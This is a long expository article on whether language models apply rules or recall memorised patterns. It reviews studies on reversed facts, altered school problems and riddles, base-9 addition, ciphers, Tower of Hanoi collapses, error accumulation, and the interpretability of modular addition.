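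Other remedies rely on what models can already do with facts in a prompt. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, had models draw inferences from facts in the prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. Retrieval looks up the relevant document when someone asks a question and puts it in the prompt. A text search can find the sentence about Hawthorne from either the name or the title *Abyssal Melodies*, and the model can then use the fact in either direction. But the system has to search for the right thing, and a model that must answer immediately can still fail when the question depends on a long chain of facts.

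Chain of thought works very well for comparisons and two-step questions, because the model writes down the missing fact and can then read it as it reads the prompt. It helps less with a reversed fact, because the name the model would need to write is the one it can't recall. Sometimes the model can find the answer indirectly. Allen-Zhu and Li describe GPT-4 finding the Bible verse before a given one by writing the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. This may be partly because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall, an effect reported in *Thinking to Recall* (2026).

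### Do people need the extra steps too?

People also recall things more easily in the order they learned them. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and psychologists have found the same asymmetry in many memory experiments. Calderon and colleagues compare the models' failures to having a name on the tip of your tongue, where thinking about related things often helps you recall it.

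A model's need to write out intermediate steps is weak evidence against principled use. Someone asked about the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* will probably think of Lennon first, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't apply what they know. A model that must answer immediately has to do both steps within a fixed number of layers. Writing "John Lennon" first takes the place of the silent step, and the model then applies the second fact correctly.

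The reversal failure is harder to excuse, because it involves one fact and no calculation. People are also slower in the backward direction. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the models' score of zero, but they did not give people the same test. The same models reverse a fact correctly when they read it in the prompt, so the failure lies in accessing facts stored in the weights. The models meet the definition of principled knowledge manipulation for many facts in the prompt, but not for facts they learned in training.

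## Do language models reason or recall when a familiar problem is altered?

Even when a prompt contains everything needed to solve a problem, a model may answer correctly by recalling how similar problems in its training data usually go, rather than by working through it. To test for this, researchers alter a familiar problem and compare the scores. If they change only something irrelevant, such as a name, a model that works through the problem should do just as well as before. If they change something that matters, that model's answer should change too, whereas a model that relies on recall should often give the old one.

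### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled in each template 50 ways, and tested 25 models on the resulting problems. In another version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

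| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Most models' accuracy fell by a few points when only the names and numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching each problem to similar ones in their training data, which may have included the originals.

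Some of these losses could be chance. If we treat the 100 originals as a random sample of such problems, the standard error of Phi-3-mini's score on them is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 points,

so a loss of 4.3 points is unremarkable. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a significance test that treats the original score as exact. They concede that the changes are not significant under a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores.

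Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical analysis that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight models, and for five of these the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that larger numbers should not matter, because models like Gemma 2 9B add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But a model that can do a sum in isolation may still get it wrong in the middle of a longer problem.

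Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the originals than on the variants, which hints at recall. However, all 25 took the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would benefit. A model with no significant change may still have been affected, since 100 problems are too few to detect a small loss. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence of recall, especially for the strongest models, whose scores hardly changed.

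### Clauses that do not matter

Chance cannot explain the losses caused by irrelevant clauses. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both did their arithmetic correctly but subtracted the five smaller kiwis, answering 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar problems in the training data usually called for a subtraction. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt hardly helped several models.

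Some of the added clauses make the question ambiguous, though. In another problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might reasonably do the same. Pupils also learn that the numbers in a school problem are usually meant to be used, so some would probably subtract the small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how many would.

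At least one newer model seems to handle unneeded context better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models. Some tests added plausible but irrelevant sentences, at five levels of severity. Golsefid counted a model as collapsing if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. GPT-4o-mini, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had also tested, collapsed when the tests added unneeded context, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash handled such additions well.

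The two tests are not equally hard. A model could lose almost a fifth of its accuracy without counting as collapsed, and Golsefid used another language model to check that the added sentences were irrelevant, which probably removed ambiguous ones. Even so, the large losses of 2024 are not a fixed property of language models. Writing out the steps may partly explain why some models lose less. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested small models on school problems with irrelevant sentences containing numbers added at the start. Models that wrote out their reasoning were generally more robust than those that reasoned only in internal vectors.

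### Adding in base 9

Another way to alter a problem is to keep the procedure but change a convention. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a programming language that counts list items from 1 instead of 0. The simplest was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10.

In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. The method is the one children learn for base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

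These are GPT-4's scores when it wrote out its steps:

| Base | No examples in the prompt | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the instruction to use base 9 as intended. When Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes next in that base, it was right 90% of the time.

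GPT-4's addition scores in different bases fit the frequency of each base in the training data better than the difficulty of the sums. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that addition might be intrinsically harder in some bases, since sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average than in base 10. By that reasoning base 8 should be harder still, but GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9. It also did better in base 16 than in base 11, and bases 8 and 16 are both common in computing.

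Although its accuracy dropped from 98% to 39%, GPT-4 must have carried out something like base-9 addition on many of the problems. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Reciting base-10 answers would be right for only about a quarter of random two-digit sums, those in which neither column reaches nine. But a general procedure for adding in any base should not work so much better in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which agrees with the small networks in which a general method formed alongside memorised answers.

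The worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base 9, so a good part of the gap came from failing to find or follow a procedure that it could largely manage when shown how. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people would do well with enough time, but did not test this.

### Common ciphers and likely answers

The base-9 scores come from the models of early 2023. Another set of experiments began with the same generation of models and later included one trained specifically to reason. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, expected a model to do better when a task is common in such text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.

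In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When McCoy and colleagues encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Decoding takes the same number of steps with either shift, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online.

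GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. It put a reversed list of words back in order 97% of the time when they made a likely sentence and 53% of the time when they did not.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's imperfect decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in that place. Combining the two gives odds for the right word of

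10 × (1/100) = 1/10,

so the model will probably write the wrong one. If the right word were the common one, the odds in its favour would be 1,000 to 1. Exact decoding would exclude every wrong word, and the frequencies would then make no difference.

So the effect is good evidence that GPT-4 was not carrying out the shift exactly. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 lacked the rule, because someone who knows the rule but applies it unreliably could also favour likely words. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting. This complicates the distinction between slips, which are supposed to be scattered, and errors from a shortcut, which are biased in one direction. Slips can also be biased if the system fills in what it missed with likely words.

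A year later, the team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller than it was for GPT-4.

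The difference between common and rare tasks, by contrast, had almost disappeared. o1-preview was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, though it wrote much more reasoning for the second letters. Some of the difference returned on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

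*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, decoded a cipher correctly, but only after a long chain of thought containing repeated doubts about the result because it was not sensible English. When R1 had to encode a text, its steps were correct but its final answer was wrong. One example can't show how often this happens, but it fits the pattern of models doing worse when the correct answer is unlikely text, as an encoded message is.

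### Riddles without the trick

Changing a detail that the answer depends on tests recall more directly, because the original answer becomes wrong. In one well-known riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. If only five people take an egg, there is no trick, and one egg remains because 6 − 5 = 1.

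For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough. They gave all 60 versions to nine models, ten times each. They also tested 100 people, who each answered three original and three altered riddles with no time limit.

| Who answered | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
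| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |

The models did worse when the riddles were altered to be easier. In about 91% of their errors on the altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, reading a real riddle too literally.

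To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The best models reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is stronger evidence of recall than a drop in the average score, because the altered riddles being harder overall could explain the drop but not the pattern.

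The comparison between people and models is less fair on the original riddles than on the altered ones, because the team discarded people's answers to riddles they already knew but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised. The answer key for the altered riddles also rejects some defensible answers. In one original riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the key accepts only the answer that there were four people, although three people could also have one fish each, with one left over.

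The models also had to give one definite answer with a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that none used its reasoning mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored high, may be an exception. Greenblatt noted in the tests of two-step questions that users could not switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so its successor may have reasoned before answering. Either way, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than people on the altered riddles, so not all language models share this failure.

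Reasoning does not always prevent such errors. Golsefid's tests included arithmetic problems with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say so. All four models did badly on these, including o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. They tended to calculate an answer anyway.

Someone who asks "How is that possible?" usually has a trick in mind, so it is sensible to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the problem needed a trick. That describes the errors fairly, but the models often did take the change into account, since they answered about half of the altered riddles correctly and recalling the original solution would rarely have given the right answer.

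### Questions about missing pictures

Researchers can test for recall by altering a problem and seeing whether models fail, or by removing information the problem depends on and seeing whether they still succeed. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models questions about images and videos from six benchmarks, but left out the images and didn't mention that they were missing. On average, the models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

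That figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions with the images and 45% without them. It has kept 45/60 = 75% of its accuracy. But guessing alone would give 25%, so it has kept only 20 of the 35 points above chance, or 57%, which would still be a lot for a test of vision.

The models could sometimes rely on general knowledge, clues in the wording, or wrong options that were easy to rule out. To see how well a model could score using such regularities alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. As with the pneumonia scans, testing on held-out data could not reveal the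 shortcut.

The leading models did score higher with the images than without them, which suggests that they use images when they have them. But a correct answer, even with a convincing explanation, is weak evidence that a model used the image. In a separate test, the models described details of missing images more than 60% of the time on average, without any sign of uncertainty.

To find questions that can be answered without the picture, benchmark designers often tell a model that there is no picture and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse under that instruction than when the picture was missing but the question implied it was there, so this check can miss questions that a model can answer from the text alone.

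## Why do models break down on longer versions of a problem?

Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a rule by giving it longer versions of the same kind of problem. Long multiplication repeats the same few steps, so the method pupils learn for three-digit numbers works just as well for thirty-digit ones. If a pupil can multiply short numbers but not long ones, we suspect they never learned the method. Similarly, a model whose performance collapses on longer problems has probably learned patterns that cover only the short ones. This seemed to be true of the meta-trained networks, which failed when one extra word was added.

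But a longer problem also gives a solver more chances to make a mistake. To tell whether a collapse in accuracy shows that the model hasn't learned the rule, we therefore need to know how often a solver that has the rule would fail at the same length.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents calculations as graphs, in which each node is a number and arrows lead to it from the numbers used to compute it. To multiply 7 by 49, we first multiply 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and the answer is 343. Longer numbers make the graph wider, with more values to keep track of, and deeper, with longer chains of steps.

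In one study, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers approached five digits. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but very badly on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it to write out every step. One run continued for 420,000 training steps, at a cost of $50,000, without any improvement on larger problems.

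Dziri and colleagues counted how often each part of a test calculation, traced back to its inputs, had occurred in the training data. The parts had occurred considerably more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. They concluded that the models match pieces of familiar calculations instead of working through the method. But the team did not vary frequency by itself, so this is a correlation, and the common parts may also have been easier.

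When a model in the same study wrote out its steps for multiplying a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of its correct answers came after at least one mistake in the steps. The written steps alone therefore can't have produced those answers.

Dziri and colleagues also separated local errors, where a step is wrong although its inputs are right, from propagation errors, where the step is right but an input is wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, which the team took as a sign that models can do single steps but can't combine them. But a slip early in a long calculation makes nearly every later result wrong. In a chain of ten steps, a slip at the third produces one local error and seven propagation errors, even if the solver combines the steps perfectly.

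### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, ran a similar test on models trained to reason before answering. This is the Apple study whose "complete accuracy collapse" puzzled Pavlus. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules, and a simulator checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which most models failed |
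|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue pieces on a line by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
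| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | About 30 blocks |

The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, running 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without reasoning did at least as well on the easiest puzzles and wrote much less. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both versions scored close to zero on the hardest ones.

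As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering. Near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they were mostly well below their output limit. The drop was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. This looks like giving up, which is weak evidence about whether the models had learned rules for solving the puzzles, because a person who knew the rules might also stop early if they expected to fail at a list of a thousand moves.

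Shojaee and colleagues then put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping, so failing to find a strategy can't be the whole explanation.

### Which failures were real?

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that many of the failures came from the design of the experiments.

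One correct objection is that the original study marked models down for failing to solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restrict their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but they reply that most models had already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

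Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output limit of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text). At about 10 tokens per move, that is enough for 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves, but not for 13. However, the models collapsed at around 8 disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models ended their answers early rather than being cut off by the limit. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

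Models surely did cut their lists of moves short in some cases, but that doesn't explain the wrong moves Shojaee and colleagues found within the lists. In the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, the first mistake typically came around move 100 of 1,023. Randomness in how models choose words wasn't responsible either, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed at 8 disks when the team turned that randomness off.

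*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication first released in July, tested the first two objections. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each setting. It asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so that no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks upwards. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

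On River Crossing, by contrast, the model succeeded even with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, once the team used only solvable puzzles. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not in the original study, so part of the improvement may come from using a better model.

The success with 100 pairs shows that a long answer by itself need not make a model fail, but the puzzle is easier than its size suggests. When the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back, repeatedly, without separating anyone from their own agent. The solution takes 2 × 100 − 3 = 197 crossings, but the solver only has to repeat those two moves. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was a real failure, while the one on large River Crossing puzzles was an artefact.

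### How small errors add up

A solver that gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, completes t moves without a mistake with probability pᵗ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accurate per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

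A solver that knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi but gets one move in a thousand wrong, on average, would fail at 10 disks almost two times out of three, so a collapse in success doesn't necessarily mean that the solver lacks the rule. The fall in success also looks sudden on a graph, because each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success.

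Dziri and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Let ε be the probability of an error at each step and c the probability of getting back to the right value after one. If s is the probability of being right at a given step, then at the next step it is at most

(1 − ε) × s + c × (1 − s)

As the number of steps grows, this bound approaches c/(c + ε). If the model never recovers from an error (c = 0), the bound falls to zero, but if ε = 0.001 and c = 0.009, it levels off at 90%. They argued that c should be tiny, because a model that is off track would return only by luck. A model that checks its work could recover more often. The proof also applies to any fallible solver, including a person, so it can't show that language models lack a rule that people have.

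Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with accuracy p on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the possible task ten times as long.

They tested this on a task that needs no planning. The model received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the team named words from the list. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one answer. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120 and GPT-5 could add 2,176 at least 80% of the time. If errors were independent, GPT-5's error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is simpler than moving disks, however, so these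 lengths don't apply to the puzzles.

The error rate did not stay constant, though. When Sinha and colleagues gave models without reasoning a record of earlier answers and put mistakes into it, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes of their own. They suggest that the models continue the text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. That would be a very direct form of pattern extrapolation. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. The effect also can't explain the first mistake in a record that has been correct until then.

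Constant slips fit the puzzle results imperfectly too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake with 10 disks at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1%. It should then have failed more than a quarter of the time at 5 disks, but it was almost perfect there. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They propose that a model's internal state drifts slightly from where it should be, because the model pays some attention to irrelevant parts of the text. The drift grows with the length c of the task, and the model makes an error when it crosses a threshold. If the drift can go in two independent directions, their formula reduces to

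accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)),

where r measures the noise. The table compares this with constant slips, when both give 50% at the same length.

| Length of task | Constant slips | Growing drift |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as long | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| Half as long | 71% | 94% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 16% |

As drift grows, scores therefore stay nearly perfect at first and then fall steeply. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the disks had shuffled labels and the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long tasks, and the formula fitted the collapse well.

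A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines, so the fit alone is modest evidence for drift. A multiplication experiment by Raju and Netrapalli is more persuasive. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place, which should make it easier to attend to the right one. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. It would be hard to explain why the labels helped so much if Flash had lacked the method.

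The formula failed completely only when Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers. The model's accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it was using different methods for different lengths, and when they forced it to follow a single method digit by digit, the formula worked again. A model that switches methods unnecessarily is not applying one rule wherever it holds, even if each method is sound.

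### Do the errors fall on particular moves?

Where a model's errors occur can help show whether it is making slips or hasn't learned the rule, which the final score alone can't show. Slips should be scattered over different moves, and a second attempt should usually correct them. A model that has learned something other than the rule should keep going wrong in the same positions.

Shojaee and colleagues found that models solving the Tower of Hanoi sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which they interpreted as inconsistent use of a strategy. But occasional random errors would produce the same pattern. With a 1% chance of error on each move, about 39% of attempts would fail within the first 50 moves and 37% would get past 100, whatever the number of disks.

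Splitting the puzzle into single moves gives better evidence. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a separate request for each move of the Tower of Hanoi. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, no move went wrong both times. We would expect this if the errors were slips rather than the result of a rule that is wrong in certain positions.

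Slips of this kind are easy to remove by voting. The system kept asking for the same move until one answer was k votes ahead. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves. By voting and discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, the system solved a 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error. With p = 0.999 but no voting, the probability of success would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

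The model had help from an ordinary program, which passed each new position to the next request and counted the votes. But the model itself worked out the position after every move, and it applied the rule correctly in over a million different positions, on a puzzle far larger than those on which reasoning models had collapsed. For the Tower of Hanoi, then, a model can apply the rule to each move and still be unable to keep applying it through one long answer.

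Checker Jumping gives a less favourable result. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were spread fairly evenly across moves, and no single move had a high error rate. On Checker Jumping, most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

Voting makes such errors more likely. If the right move has a probability of 0.4, it wins a vote only 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. The system also cannot go back after a wrong move, because each request starts from the position the last one produced.

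These errors resemble KataGo's blind spot for rings more than slips. Different models tended to fail on different moves, so the difficulty of the moves alone does not explain the errors. A model that followed the supplied strategy exactly should not fail repeatedly in one position and almost never in the next.

However, the models could often correct these errors by looking further ahead. When several answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves instead of one, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and decided the disputed move by vote. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 pieces of each colour, while single-move requests stopped working beyond 11. GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves. A wrong move probably leads to trouble that the model can detect a few moves later. So the model had the knowledge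 to find the right move, but did not use it when asked for that move alone.

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these experiments, and it is several releases older than GPT-6 Astra. The problem sizes at which these models failed are therefore weak evidence of where current models would fail.

### Writing a program instead

Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use tools. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. A computer can carry out the moves exactly, so errors don't add up.

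The program encodes the rule for any number of disks. But writing it is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. They compare using tools here to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. A better test would have been to ask for a program that solves a puzzle with unfamiliar rules, since the models could not have recalled the solution.

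Shojaee and colleagues also ask how we could expect a model to write complex code if it can't reliably carry out a series of steps. Results on the Tower of Hanoi suggest that a model can write code for a task even when it can't carry out the steps itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write a correct program for 15 disks, although it could not list the moves for 8.

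## What do models compute when they get the answer right?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have worked out its program for solving the Tower of Hanoi, or it may have recalled it from a textbook. Every right answer is ambiguous in this way, because different computations can produce the same output. More tests can narrow the possibilities, but Griffiths and colleagues also want researchers to study what happens inside the networks.

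Researchers can record and change every number in a network, so they can examine it much more thoroughly than a brain. They often train a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity, such as a planet's position, from the activity of one layer. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers edit the activity, for example by setting some units to zero or copying in the activity that a different input produced. They then check whether the output changes as it should if their explanation is right.

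### Addition on a circle

These methods have worked best on very small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

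When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching identity for the sine. Each possible answer c gets approximately this score, with some weight on each term:

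score(c) = the sum over five values of k of cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20, this happens at c = 7, because 120 − 7 is 113. With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so a little noise could make the wrong answer score higher. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

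This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and edits confirmed that the network relies on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had only been adding noise.

The same kind of edit explains the delayed jump. During training, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five frequencies and measured how well the network did on its training pairs. From about the 1,400th pass, it did worse and worse without them, so it was already coming to rely on the circular method. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about the 9,400th pass, when the network began to lose its memorised answers. The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The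 jump did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint.

This network applies one method to every pair of numbers, including the 70% it never trained on, which is principled knowledge manipulation by the definition used here. But there are no inputs above 112, so we can't tell from this result whether such a network could extend addition to larger numbers. The task alone also doesn't determine the method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same task. The circular method also appears outside transformers that read symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same delayed jump and the same identities in a model that does the addition with images.

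### Arithmetic by many narrow heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they seem to compute the answers differently. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the components that affected the answer, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance on each operation.

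Most of these units respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important units to patterns like these.

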